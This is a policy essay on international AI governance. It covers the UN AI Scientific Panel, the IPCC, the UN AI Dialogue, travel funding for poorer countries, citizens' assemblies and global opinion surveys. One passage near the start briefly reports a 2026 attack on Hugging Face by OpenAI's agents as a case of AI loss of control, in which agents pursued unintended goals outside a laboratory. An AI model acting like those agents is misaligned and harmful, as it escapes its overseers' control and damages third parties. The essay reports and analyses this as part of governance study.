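The Panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, less than four months after its first meeting, and had published at least two shorter briefs by late November. In the report, the members warned that the gap between AI's capabilities and methods of managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". They also found that no reliable methods exist for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. At the launch, Bengio said science could not guarantee that more capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release (2026).

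The report is less informative about engineered pandemics. The Panel found that AI is lowering the expertise needed to develop biological agents, but that the extent of the danger remains poorly understood. It also excluded military chemical and biological risks, which fall outside its mandate. An international body advised by the Panel would therefore need another source of advice on state weapons programmes.

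The first brief appeared on 21 September, two days before the Security Council discussed AI. It deals with that summer's attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. In the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio explained that researchers had long expected loss of control to require an AI system with a goal its developers didn't intend, the ability to pursue that goal, and surroundings that allow it. All three conditions had now occurred together outside a laboratory.

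In *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI did not predict a severe loss of control or estimate its probability or timing. But the Panel refused to treat its uncertainty as a sign of safety.

The Panel has told governments plainly that a catastrophe is possible and how one might happen, but not how likely it is. Governments need at least a rough idea of the likelihood to decide whether a precaution is worth taking.

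The members probably couldn't have agreed on a number. On the day the brief came out, a journalist asked some of them about a former Anthropic employee's warning that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Joëlle Barral, a member who works for Google DeepMind, replied that "investing in fear is not that helpful", according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*. Her employer has an obvious interest in calming fears about AI, but Ressa, who doesn't work for an AI company, also criticised apocalyptic language. Bengio wanted people to separate what scientists know from what they can plausibly extrapolate, and said experts still disagreed about the extrapolations.

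The preliminary report shows little of this disagreement. It represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point. Britain had asked the members in February to publish their procedures for handling differences of opinion. It would be good if each member estimated the chance of a catastrophe by a given date and the Panel published all 40 estimates without names. If half the members said 1 per cent and half said 20 per cent, governments would learn more from those estimates than from a sentence every member could accept.

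The later brief is about how countries can build the skills to benefit from AI. It finds, according to UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, that countries don't need to develop the most advanced models themselves. China had urged the Panel to make this subject a "core issue", but many developing countries share this interest, so the choice of topic is no sign of Chinese control.

### Climate scientists and the approval of governments

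The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded in 1988, gives governments much more control. Governments and observer organisations nominate its authors, and a bureau of scientists elected by the governments selects them. In 2025 the bureau chose 664 experts from 111 countries for the current cycle of reports, the seventh. About 51 per cent came from developing countries or economies in transition (mostly former communist states), up from 44 per cent in the sixth cycle and 37 per cent in the fifth.

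Governments also control part of the text. The authors write a long report and a short summary for policymakers, and all governments must agree on every line of the summary. The authors can refuse wording that contradicts the full report, but they often can't prevent a deletion. In Berlin in April 2014, governments removed figures showing how emissions had grown in countries at different income levels. Some developing countries feared that rich ones would use the figures to demand more from them. David Victor, the political scientist who favours small climate negotiations, helped write the report and criticised the removal. The figures stayed in the full report, which far fewer officials read.

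Line-by-line approval makes the science harder to dispute later, because each government has accepted the wording. But governments can still leave the IPCC, as the United States announced it was doing in January 2026.

Approval is also slow. An IPCC cycle takes five to seven years, and in 2024 and 2025 governments repeatedly failed to agree on when the next reports should appear. By contrast, the UN AI Panel published its brief on the Hugging Face attack about two months after the events. Under the IPCC's rules, a summary of that brief would have needed the consent of the American government, which opposed the Panel's existence.

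The International AI Safety Report lies between these two models. Countries at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit commissioned it. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the European Union each nominated one member of an advisory panel. More than 100 experts contributed. The independent experts, led by Bengio, had full discretion over the content, so governments could advise through their nominees but could not remove text.

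According to the *International AI safety report 2026* (2025) from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, Australia's adviser was Liming Zhu, a research director at CSIRO, the national science agency. The Australian on the UN AI Panel, Qinghua Lu, also works for CSIRO. In a country with few specialists, open applications and state nomination may both select experts from the same institution.

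The weakness of this arrangement is that more than 160 UN member states nominated nobody. A British government institute also provides the secretariat for the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so Britain is more closely connected to the work than other states are.

Bengio leads the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN AI Panel. The panel's preliminary report cites the Safety Report several times, and one of its central ideas, that by the time governments have good evidence it may be too late to act, comes from there. This isn't capture, because the panel's 40 members elected Bengio themselves and many of them have little connection to his research. But when the two reports agree, governments should not treat them as independent confirmations.

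### Choosing a method

An open call can reach people their governments would never nominate. Philippine prosecutors pursued Ressa for years over her journalism, so the government was unlikely to nominate her then. But an open call gives power to the officials who sort the applications. State nomination gives governments a reason to read the results, but they may send loyal officials instead of good scientists. Combining the two methods, as the UN did, seems sensible if the UN publishes who nominated each member.

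Serving in a personal capacity lets experts disagree with their governments. The UN AI Panel's members have also promised not to take instructions from any government, but this promise is weaker for someone whose salary comes from a state-owned bank or laboratory. When experts openly represent their countries, their statements are easier to interpret, but they may bargain over facts. The Safety Report avoids most of these problems by having independent experts write and national representatives advise.

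Regional quotas, often seen as sacrificing quality for fairness, may lower quality only slightly. Suppose that ability follows the same bell curve in every region, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, as on an IQ test. If the best 40 of 2,600 applicants were chosen, they would need a score of at least about 132. If eight places were reserved for a region with 300 applicants, those applicants would need about 129. The gap would be larger if fewer people in that region had access to good training.

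Quotas can also make a panel more accurate as a group. Suppose each expert's estimate of a risk has an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two experts have a correlation of ρ. If n experts average their estimates, the variance of the error is

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

With 40 experts and a correlation of 0.5, the variance of their average is 0.51σ², slightly higher than for two independent experts. Reducing the correlation to 0.2 lowers it to 0.22σ². Adding more people of the same kind would help very little, because the variance cannot fall below ρσ².

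People from different regions lower the correlation only if they have learned different things. A quota based on nationality can fill up with people who trained and work at the same few universities. If the two-person limit had also applied to the country where members work, the UN would have had to replace at least five of the seven members in the United States. The Panel would then have lost some excellent scientists, including several from developing countries, so a looser limit of perhaps four would be a better compromise.

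The hardest decision is whether governments must approve the experts' text. For slow dangers such as climate change, wide acceptance may justify several years of negotiation and the loss of a few figures. Requiring approval is a poor choice for AI or a new pathogen, because a warning can be out of date within months and the state with the most to hide would have a veto. Governments could instead have 30 days to comment publicly on a draft. The experts would have to answer each comment but could keep their wording.

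Even without a veto, governments keep some influence over the experts. No state can edit the UN AI Panel's reports, but the General Assembly can reconsider the Panel's terms of reference in its 2027 review of digital cooperation. That review comes a few months after the Panel's next annual report is due in May.

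## Making attendance count for poorer countries

A warning from the UN AI Panel is little use to a government that has no chance to act on it. The UN AI Dialogue, a yearly forum open to every member state, is partly meant to give governments that chance. It first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. In the UN press release carried by IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026), the organisers promised developing countries "full standing to shape outcomes".

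### The first UN AI Dialogue

The Dialogue did well on formal inclusion. The UN's FAQ reports delegations from 163 countries, more than 60 ministers and over 3,000 participants in all, which leaves at least 30 member states that sent nobody. The United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward* records a higher figure of 4,200 from the closing ceremony, but this counts people who registered.

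Six months of regional and online consultations came first and drew 1,532 written submissions. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, note that more than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa. That is a better balance than at most international meetings, probably because sending a document requires no visa or air fare.

It is much harder to tell whether the submissions changed anything. The General Assembly had already fixed seven themes in August 2025, and the organisers grouped them into four for the meeting. Almost 200 people and organisations asked to help lead the discussions, according to a letter from the United Nations (2026), but each discussion had only two co-chairs, one from a government and one from outside government. Global Network Initiative's *Report on Designing AI Governance* describes a meeting in Geneva the day after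 the Dialogue, where participants asked how the organisers had chosen contributors and used their comments. Some civil society groups said they had had no chance to engage.

Speaking time was also limited. The government session on the second afternoon was scheduled for 90 minutes, enough for 30 three-minute speeches. Hearing all 163 delegations at that length would have taken more than eight hours. One co-chair, Estonia's ambassador Rein Tammsaar, acknowledged criticism that the Dialogue could not accommodate every member state.

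Longer speeches might not have helped much, because the Dialogue does not negotiate. It ends with a summary that the co-chairs write on their own responsibility. The UN argues that this design lets every country take part on an equal footing, and it does keep small delegations from being outmanoeuvred over a treaty text. But taking part equally is not worth very much if the resulting document doesn't commit any country to act.

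### What a small delegation misses

In climate negotiations, where countries contest the wording of a text, governments have asked the organisers to hold no more than six meetings at once where possible. With six meetings running, a delegation of two can cover at most a third of them, and fewer when a delegate has to rest or consult the ministry. Two delegates is a realistic number for a poor country. For one current set of treaty talks, a United Nations travel fund pays for at most two delegates from each developing country, and gives priority to the least developed countries and small islands.

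Countries can lose the chance to object to a decision if they are out of the room when it is adopted, as happened at the climate conference in Dubai in December 2023. Soon after opening the final session, the conference president brought down the gavel on the main decision, which dealt with fossil fuels. Under the consensus rule, any one of the 39 countries in the Alliance of Small Island States could have objected, but their delegates were not in the room because they were still agreeing on a common position. Samoa's negotiator, Anne Rasmussen, told the conference what had happened and explained why the text fell short. The audience gave her a standing ovation, but the decision stood.

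Meetings that overrun cause similar trouble. The 2019 climate conference in Madrid ended almost two days late, and some delegates from poorer countries had already left to catch their flights.

The number of people on a delegation list is a poor measure of negotiating strength. For the 2021 climate conference in Glasgow, the provisional list showed 373 people for the Democratic Republic of the Congo, more than for Russia or the United States. Such lists often include businesspeople, campaigners and officials who never negotiate. Comparing delegation sizes with results wouldn't show how much size matters either, because the countries that can afford many skilled negotiators usually have other kinds of power. It is more useful to count the people in each delegation who understand the subject and are authorised to negotiate.

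Many countries have few such people for AI. A speaker at a United Nations meeting said that fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy, so delegates from the rest may arrive without instructions. The speaker also argued that the countries and companies with the most computing power have more influence over which risks researchers measure and which languages they test. A delegate who suspects that a model is dangerous in Wolof may therefore lack the test results needed to prove it.

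Language affects the delegates too. The UN interprets its formal meetings into six languages, but small groups usually draft in English without interpreters. The Dialogue's other co-chair, El Salvador's ambassador Egriselda López, said language barriers were part of the reason Indigenous peoples, women's groups and environmental groups were missing in Geneva. She thought this made the regional consultations especially valuable.

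The Dialogue was easier for small delegations to manage than a climate conference. The organisers ran no more than two thematic discussions at once, so two people could cover the official programme. But there were 59 side events, and two other UN technology meetings overlapped with it in Geneva. Participants complained that clashing meetings made it hard to follow the important conversations.

### Capacity first or safety first

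Unlike most other groups, governments had ranked capacity building above safety in the consultations, and their speeches in Geneva followed the same pattern. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) found that universal access to AI was the theme most likely to produce commitments. In their speeches, governments said very little about which forum should prevent AI from threatening peace or security.

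The co-chairs' summary listed four areas of "emerging convergence", which appear in UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*:

1. AI offers large benefits if countries weigh them against the risks and build real capacity.
2. Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions decide which countries can develop and govern AI.
3. Human rights, and particularly the protection of children, matter throughout the life of an AI system.
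4. No government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

Three of the four discussions in Geneva, on opportunities, capacity and human rights, have matching items on this list. The fourth, on safe and secure AI, is covered only by a phrase about compatible approaches in the last item. None of the four mentions biological weapons or the loss of human control, although the UN AI Panel had presented its warning about catastrophic outcomes at the same meeting.

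If poorer countries gain real influence over the Dialogue's agenda, they may well use it to spend less time on catastrophe, which should worry anyone who hopes the Dialogue will reduce catastrophic risk. They have good reasons to do so. A health minister with too few doctors can see what an AI diagnostic tool would do this year, whereas a loss of control over AI may never happen, and her government could do little to prevent it.

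The ranking is weaker evidence than it looks, though. Those who put safety second may still support it, and a ranking doesn't show how large the gap was. "Capacity" also covers very different things. A government could spend the same grant on chips for a national data centre or on a team that tests models and responds to incidents. Such a team is a safety measure, and most countries lack one.

A forum on catastrophic risk could therefore offer a bargain in which richer countries pay for testing teams and give them access to models, and recipient countries agree to report incidents and apply common safety rules. It could also reserve a fixed part of every agenda for catastrophic risks, so they don't compete with more immediate needs. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) suggests a milder step, having the next co-chairs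 use the Panel's findings to guide the consultations and the meeting's structure. At a discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarised, some participants thought the Panel's report had already moved the UN beyond capacity building and into safety.

Aneja and Gupta object to the emphasis on capacity for a different reason. They think it assumes more AI is always good for poor countries and distracts from who profits when a risky technology spreads. Their objection and the one based on catastrophic risk lead to a similar practical request, that safety and rights should not come after access.

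### What the coalitions asked for

Five coalitions of civil society groups jointly assessed the Dialogue in the *Civil Society Read Out Report* (Global Network Initiative, 2026), published at the end of July. They welcomed the Dialogue as a start but complained that women and Indigenous peoples were underrepresented, and that governments and other participants had few chances to talk to each other directly. They asked the UN to help people from the Global South get visas, to continue the online and regional consultations, and to give at least two weeks' notice of changes to panels. They also wanted a way to contribute for people who could not attend or could not get a turn to speak.

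The groups demanding better access also made requests about catastrophic risk. They wanted the summary to support a precautionary approach and to call for bans or pauses on certain uses of AI, including systems that significantly increase chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats.

The co-chairs' four points of convergence adopt the general language about human rights and cooperation, but not the precautionary approach or the bans. They also leave out visas, travel money, women and Indigenous peoples. López and Tammsaar had acknowledged several of these problems in person, but the UN has made few firm promises about them. Its FAQ says that travel support will again depend on voluntary contributions, and that the UN will decide separately how member states take part each year.

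The second Dialogue will be in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, with new co-chairs from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea. The move makes visas a bigger problem. The United States is bound by treaty to let government representatives reach the UN, but in 2025 it refused a visa to the Palestinian president, Mahmoud Abbas. From January 2026 it barred or restricted visitors from nearly 40 countries, many in Africa. The restrictions exempted diplomats travelling to the UN, but not most academics and campaigners. Regional meetings that can put items on the agenda would help people who can't get in, and Aneja and Gupta propose permanent regional hubs of this kind.

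There may be little time to try them. The UN calls the Dialogue a recurring annual event, but participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarised noted that its mandate covers only one more session.

### Paying for travel

Travel funds are the simplest remedy. For UN talks on cybersecurity, UNODA (2026) offers delegates donor-funded flights, accommodation and a daily allowance.

The longest test of this approach comes from the Codex Alimentarius Commission, which sets international food standards for the World Health Organization and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. Attendance can decide a vote there. In 2012 the Commission voted 69 to 67, with 7 abstentions, to set residue limits for ractopamine, a drug that makes pigs and cattle leaner. The limits made it easier for exporters to defend meat from treated animals. About 40 members cast no vote, and two more opponents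 in the room would have tied the vote and defeated the proposal.

From 2004 to 2015, a trust fund paid for officials from developing countries to attend Codex meetings. Its evaluators found that it had clearly widened attendance but had made less progress on its other aims of strengthening countries' participation in the meetings and improving their scientific contributions. This is roughly what one would expect, because paying for travel does not provide laboratories or help ministries decide what position to take.

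One of the fund's projects did address the lack of data. It tested sorghum in Burkina Faso, Ethiopia, Mali and Sudan for poisons produced by mould, which gave the experts who assess such poisons more African evidence. A second fund replaced the first in 2016 and shifted the emphasis to supporting countries over several years as they build the national committees that prepare their positions. The equivalent for AI would be to fund a small office in a country's capital before funding a delegate's stay in New York.

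### Sharing delegates and advisers

Countries that can't each staff six meetings can divide the meetings between them. During negotiations for the World Health Organization's 2003 tobacco treaty, African states agreed on common positions and pressed for a comprehensive ban on tobacco advertising. The treaty requires such a ban, except where a country's constitution prevents it. Many health groups also wanted this ban, so the African states weren't solely responsible for it, but speaking together made them hard to ignore.

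The small islands have shared advisers as well as delegates. Lawyers from a London organisation, the Foundation for International Environmental Law and Development, began helping them around 1990. In 1994 the islands proposed the first draft of what became the Kyoto Protocol. It would have required rich countries to cut carbon dioxide emissions by 20 per cent by 2005, but the final protocol was much weaker. The islands later campaigned to limit warming to 1.5°C, with scientific help from Climate Analytics, a research institute based in Germany. The Paris Agreement of 2015 included that figure as a goal to pursue. Good advice helped very small countries get their proposals onto the agenda, but they could not make large emitters comply.

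Pooling has drawbacks too. Agreeing on a common position takes time, which is why the island states were outside the room in Dubai. A common position also hides disagreements among members. A regional AI delegation might include one country that earns money from data centres and another that only worries about what the models could do.

For AI, a shared testing team may be more useful than shared diplomats. If ten evaluators cost $200,000 each a year, the team would cost one country $2 million, but 20 countries could share it for $100,000 each. The UN already runs many programmes to build AI skills, but they are scattered. At the Dialogue, UNESCO's representative counted 623 initiatives across 66 UN bodies, only 87 of which involved more than one body. They produced mostly tools and research, with much less training.

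### Paying for research

The Degrees Initiative, a British organisation, pays scientists in developing countries to study solar geoengineering, which means cooling the planet by reflecting some sunlight away. Its first grants, in 2018, gave eight teams a total of $430,000, or about $54,000 each. The aim is for countries that might suffer from a change in rainfall to have their own experts before anyone decides whether to use the technology.

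The money has paid for research on local questions that scientists elsewhere had neglected. A team in South Africa calculated that geoengineering could offset about 90 per cent of the increase in the risk of droughts like the one that nearly emptied Cape Town's reservoirs in 2018. But a study with a grantee in Bangladesh found that, in a high-warming scenario, geoengineering would leave about a billion more people at risk of malaria, because without it some regions would become too hot for the disease to spread easily.

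It is harder to show that the research has changed a decision. In early 2024, Switzerland proposed that the UN Environment Assembly set up an expert group on solar geoengineering. African governments opposed the plan and wanted an agreement not to use the technology, and Switzerland withdrew its proposal. By then, Degrees had funded scientists in several African countries. Its grants had not bought their governments' support, but there is also little sign that the research shaped their positions.

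### Whether funded participants can disagree

Anyone who pays for a country to take part might expect something in return. In 2010 *The Sunday Times* reported that Japan had paid the expenses of some delegates to the International Whaling Commission, and that officials from several small countries were willing to discuss selling their votes. Japan denied buying votes. The following year the Commission required members to pay their fees by bank transfer from a government account, which made it harder for anyone else to pay in cash on their behalf.

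A fund with several donors is safer from capture, especially if the donors disagree. The first Codex fund took money from the United States, which wanted the ractopamine limits, and the European Union, which opposed them, so a delegate could not have pleased both donors on that issue.

The Dialogue had some protection of this kind. Its travel support came from the ASEAN Foundation, Slovakia's foreign ministry and two German foundations, the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung and the Heinrich Böll Foundation. The UN has to publish all such contributions, and its secretariat, not the donors, selected the recipients. But four donors are still very few, and the German foundations have ties to political parties (the Social Democrats and the Greens, respectively) and get most of their money from the German state.

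Donors can influence a meeting just by choosing whom to send. CADE's *Heinrich Böll Foundation launches fellowship for Global South voices in AI governance* describes a separate programme that paid for travel and up to three nights in Geneva. It was aimed at people working on AI governance, digital rights, data justice, climate justice and related fields. These are reasonable priorities for a foundation close to the Greens, but a Kenyan biologist worried about engineered viruses would have been a less obvious candidate.

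The same problem affects research. The malaria study suggests Degrees' scientists are free to publish unwelcome results. But they can't spend the money on drought-resistant crops, even if they think that would help their country more. Critics such as the Nigerian scholar Chukwumerije Okereke oppose treating Africa as a testing ground for geoengineering, and for them even a critical study may help make the technology respectable.

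For government delegates, the best solution is probably to pay for travel from the UN's regular budget, to which every member contributes. If 130 developing countries each sent two people to a meeting at $5,000 per person, the cost would be $1.3 million, or about 0.04 per cent of a budget of more than $3 billion. The United States pays the largest share of that budget, but it could not pick the delegates, because their own governments would choose them. Campaigners and independent scientists would still need other funding, since few governments will pay for their critics to attend.

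## Bringing in ordinary people, Indigenous peoples and different cultures

A delegate whose travel the UN pays for still represents a government, which may not speak for everyone it rules. In April 1954, people in the Marshall Islands petitioned the UN to stop American nuclear tests after one test dropped fallout on inhabited atolls. The United States administered the islands on the UN's behalf, so the government that carried out the tests also represented the islanders. The UN's Trusteeship Council recommended precautions, and the tests continued until 1958.

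Democratic governments leave people out too. The United States has joined the Paris Agreement twice and left it twice, and each time nearly half the voters had chosen the president's opponent. Campaign groups speak for some of the people governments miss. Aneja and Gupta note that civil society sent the largest share of written submissions to the UN AI Dialogue. But campaigners choose themselves, and choosing participants by lottery can reach people who would never join a campaign.

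### How a global citizens' assembly works

A citizens' assembly is a group of ordinary people, chosen by lottery, who learn about a question, discuss it and make recommendations. The first global one met online from October to December 2021, around the time of the UN climate conference in Glasgow. Curato, Chalaye and colleagues (2023), in *Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis*, evaluated it. They are frank about its faults but not fully independent, since their research centre helped to found the assembly and Curato chaired one of its advisory committees. The process had six steps:

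1. An algorithm picked 100 points on the world map, favouring places where more people live. The points fell in 49 countries.
2. A community organisation near each point looked for four to six candidates within 200 kilometres. A second lottery then chose one candidate per point, so that the whole group roughly matched the world's population by sex, age, education and opinion on climate change. About a third had left school before the age of 12 or never attended.
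3. The community organisations provided internet access and interpreters, because the assembly worked mainly in English.
4. A committee of nine experts chose the question, which asked how people could deal with climate change and ecological damage fairly and effectively (Global Assembly's *The Core Assembly process*). It also advised on the speakers and the information booklet.
5. Members spent 68 hours in sessions, mostly in groups of four to six with a facilitator. The Global Assembly's process plan puts the final number of members at 98.
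6. Editors combined the groups' proposals into a People's Declaration, which the members approved by majority vote.

Recruitment was less random than the plan required. Lockdowns ruled out knocking on doors, approaching strangers was dangerous in some cities, and organisers in authoritarian states struggled to invite random people to a political event. Some organisers turned to friends and acquaintances, although the rules required at least two degrees of separation. Recruiting through personal contacts favours people who already know someone in a campaign group.

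Taking part was much harder for some members than for others. One woman in South America rode 12 kilometres by motorbike to reach her interpreter, then rode back for a night shift in a restaurant kitchen. The quality of interpretation varied, so some members may have been unable to express their views fully.

Curato and her colleagues found more learning than debate. Many members described the assembly as a class and treated the facilitators as teachers. Members watched most of the experts on recorded video and had little chance to question them. About a third had said at recruitment that climate change was not a global crisis, yet nobody argued for this view in the discussions the evaluators studied. Many members felt they had known too little to answer the recruitment question properly, so there may have been few convinced sceptics. Still, organisers should worry when nobody defends a view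 that a third of the group expressed at recruitment.

### What happened to the recommendations

Members brought experience that few diplomats have. Mulki Devi, a farmer from Bihar in India, described crops rotting in the fields because of heat and changed rainfall, and said that those who suffer most should have a place in climate decisions (Global Assembly, 2022). The declaration took up her point and called for more influence for poor countries, Indigenous peoples, women, children and small farmers, according to *Global Assembly demands climate action*.

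Guterres and the president of the Glasgow conference praised the assembly, and 97 per cent of the members who answered a survey found it valuable. But Curato and colleagues found little evidence that it influenced climate policy. No negotiator had to respond to the declaration, which was still an interim draft when the conference began. The assembly's broad question also led to general statements that were hard to turn into treaty text. One organiser admitted that the team had expected institutions to ignore the results.

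The next assembly had closer ties to a government. Brazil, which chaired the 2025 climate conference, launched a Citizens' Track for public participation that November (Iswe Foundation's *COP30 Presidency launches Citizens' Track to bring people's voices into climate decision-making*). As part of the track, 105 people from more than 60 countries discussed how to feed everyone while tackling climate change. They produced 22 recommendations (Global Citizens' Assembly's *Global assemblies*).

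The narrower subject was an improvement, but the members met after the conference had ended, for 42 hours between January and March 2026 (Global Citizens' Assembly's *22 Calls to Action*). The organisers offer the recommendations to everyone from villages to global negotiators, so no particular institution has to respond to them.

### The arithmetic of the lottery

If 100 seats go to people drawn at random from the whole world, a country can expect as many seats as its percentage of the world's population. India gets about 18, China 17 and the United States 4. By chance, India's number would vary between about 10 and 25 in 19 lotteries out of 20. The 2021 organisers limited this variation by capping the seats for each place, and ended up with 18 members from India, 18 from China and 5 from the United States.

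Small countries usually get nothing. In a world of 8.2 billion people, a country of 8 million has no seat with probability

(1 − 8/8,200)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.91.

An assembly would need about 700 people to give that country an even chance of a seat. The 2021 lottery missed Haiti, the Bahamas and all the Pacific island states, which are some of the places that climate change threatens most.

Reserving seats for regions is one possible remedy. The table shows what would happen if each of the UN's five regional groups had 20 of the 100 seats.

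| | Drawn by population | 20 seats per region |
|---|---|---|
| Expected seats for India | 18 | 6 |
| Expected seats for China | 17 | 6 |
| Expected seats for the United States | 4 | 7 |
| Chance of no seat, country of 8 million in Eastern Europe | 91% | 61% |
| Chance of no seat, country of 8 million in Asia | 91% | 97% |

The United States would have more seats than India despite having a quarter as many people, and an Eastern European would be about 14 times as likely as an Asian to get a seat. Small countries in Asia would do worse than before, because they would compete with India and China for only 20 seats.

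Small states already have an equal vote in the General Assembly, so a citizens' assembly doesn't need to correct for their size. Giving every person an equal chance of selection seems the better default. The 2026 lottery slightly favoured places at higher climate risk (Global Citizens' Assembly), which the all-affected principle supports. There is less reason to depart from equal chances for a danger that threatens everyone, such as human extinction.

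### Who sets the question and who must answer

Choosing members by lottery doesn't stop the organisers from steering the outcome. In 2021 the expert committee concentrated on what could be done within five years and set aside "degrowth", the idea that rich economies should shrink. It also paid much more attention to cutting emissions than to adapting to a hotter climate. The members' discussions had the same gaps. Curato and her colleagues suggest that the committee's framing may partly explain this, though they can't prove it. The neglect of adaptation is more suspicious, because most of the members they interviewed had experienced severe effects of climate change.

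Organisers can reduce this influence by letting members amend the question in the first session and call their own witnesses. Experts who disagree could each choose an equal share of the evidence. On advanced AI, for example, experts who fear a loss of control could pick half the speakers, and experts who think this fear is exaggerated could pick the other half, as long as members had time to question both sides.

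The common complaint that ordinary people know too little about pathogens or AI is a good reason to leave estimates of the danger to experts, but not the choice of how much risk to accept. The 2021 expert committee wanted assembly members to give moral guidance instead of detailed policy, but moral questions can be specific. An assembly could decide, for example, whether a company should have to show that it can control an AI system before releasing it, even if this delayed new medicines by a year.

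Whether governments listen to an assembly depends partly on who convened it. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) contrasts the 2021 Global Assembly, which nobody in power had requested, with national assemblies, which usually have a mandate from a politician or parliament. Ireland's parliament set up an assembly in 2016 that considered the country's ban on abortion. Of the members who voted, 64 per cent favoured allowing abortion for any reason, and in a 2018 referendum 66 per cent of voters chose to repeal the ban.

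A mandate doesn't guarantee that a government will adopt an assembly's proposals. President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a French climate assembly "without filter", but he rejected some and his government weakened others. In 2021 the assembly's members gave the government an average of 3.3 out of 10 for its response. A mandate also lets a government choose the question, so it can avoid subjects that embarrass it. An international body could promise in advance to answer each recommendation publicly within 90 days, and let someone else choose the question.

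### Asking the world about AI

Surveys reach more people than assemblies, for less money. The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that studies public participation in decisions about technology, puts the cost of a global assembly at more than $10 million. It says the first of its online consultations, called Global Dialogues, was 10 to 100 times cheaper than traditional methods. Participants answer questions about AI and explain their reasons. The project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* reports that seven rounds reached more than 6,000 people in 70 countries.

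In those rounds, 58 per cent said they trusted AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. While 55 per cent trusted the chatbots, only 34 per cent trusted the companies that make them. And 37 per cent agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their government representatives (Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI*). If these figures are roughly right, many people would not think a government delegate could adequately speak for them. But the headline findings are about trust, companionship and jobs, and offer little evidence about catastrophic risk.

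The project calls its participants a representative sample of the globe. Hadfield and Konya (2026), in *The Global Representativeness Index*, tested this, although Hadfield works for the project. If pᵢ is a group's share of the sample and qᵢ its share of the world's population, their index is

1 − ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|,

so a perfect match scores 1. The Global Dialogues score 0.99 on gender but only 0.34 when the groups combine country, gender and age. Even an ideal sample of 1,000 people could reach only 0.79 on that measure, because there are so many groups.

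Researchers can correct an unbalanced sample by giving more weight to people from under-represented groups, but then a few people's answers count for a lot. Hadfield and Konya calculate that a typical round of about 1,000 people is only as precise as a random sample of 189, so the margin of error grows from about 3 percentage points to about 7. Weighting also can't supply the opinions of the roughly one quarter of humanity who are offline, and rural people are badly under-represented. The 58 per cent figure is best read as the view of people who do online surveys.

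Pollsters seldom ask about extinction, and when they do, they tend to survey rich countries. YouGov found that 9 to 16 per cent of people in a group of Western countries put AI among the three most likely causes of human extinction, while 53 to 65 per cent chose nuclear war. Elsewhere, researchers mostly ask about danger in general. In a survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, just over a third ranked AI among their top concerns for the next five years (GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern*).

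The largest regional comparison comes from an older survey, the 2019 World Risk Poll, for which the Lloyd's Register Foundation commissioned interviews in 142 countries. Nearly half of people in North America and Latin America expected AI to do mostly harm over the next 20 years, compared with about a tenth in East Asia. The poll predates today's chatbots, and people who expect AI to do harm may not expect a catastrophe.

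### Measured and assumed differences between cultures

The ranking of countries can change completely with the question asked, so culture may not explain such gaps. The next table compares two surveys from 2025. GlobeScan's *Global Divide in AI Sentiment* (2026) gives the share of Generation Z (people born roughly between the late 1990s and early 2010s) who called the dangers of AI "very serious". Pew Research Center (2025) asked adults whether they were more concerned or more excited about AI, and New Space Economy's *New Poll* summarises the results.

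| Country | Young people who call the dangers "very serious" | Adults more concerned than excited |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 40% | 50% |
| India | 40% | 19% |
| Brazil | 23% | 48% |
| South Korea | 21% | 16% |

India ties for the country most worried about AI in GlobeScan's survey of 33 countries, but appears relaxed about it in Pew's. Brazil shows the reverse pattern. The surveys cover different age groups, which may explain some of the difference. People can also think a technology is very dangerous and still be excited about it. In Indonesia, for example, 39 per cent of young people told GlobeScan that AI's dangers were very serious, yet Stanford HAI (2026) places Southeast Asian countries among the most optimistic about AI.

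Opinions also change faster than cultures. Stanford HAI reports that the share of Indians who say AI products make them nervous rose by 14 percentage points in a year. News or experience with the products is a likelier cause than a change in values. Translation can create false differences too. Curato and her colleagues doubt that "climate crisis", the term used in the 2021 recruitment question, means the same thing everywhere.

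Even when there is a real gap between countries, a person's country is a weak predictor of their view. Suppose 40 per cent of people in one country think AI is very dangerous and 20 per cent do in another country of equal size. Overall, 30 per cent hold this view, so the total variance is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Each country is 0.1 from the average, so the variance between countries is 0.1² = 0.01, or about 5 per cent of the total. The other 95 per cent is disagreement among people in the same country.

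In *Whence Differences in Value Priorities?* (2011), Ronald Fischer and Shalom Schwartz found that countries agree more than they disagree about which values matter most, with conformity as the main exception. A body that appoints one person to present "African values" or "Asian values" is therefore assuming that the region shares one set of values, which it should check first. It would learn more from several people from each region, including some who disagree with each other.

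### Channels for Indigenous peoples

Indigenous peoples have a different kind of claim, because many had their own governments before a state took control of their land. About 476 million people are Indigenous, or 6 per cent of humanity, so they could expect six seats in an assembly of 100 people chosen by global lottery. But they belong to thousands of separate peoples. The Sámi of northern Europe, who number perhaps 80,000, would win a seat in about one such assembly in a thousand. Many Indigenous peoples also want to choose their own representatives, which a lottery doesn't allow.

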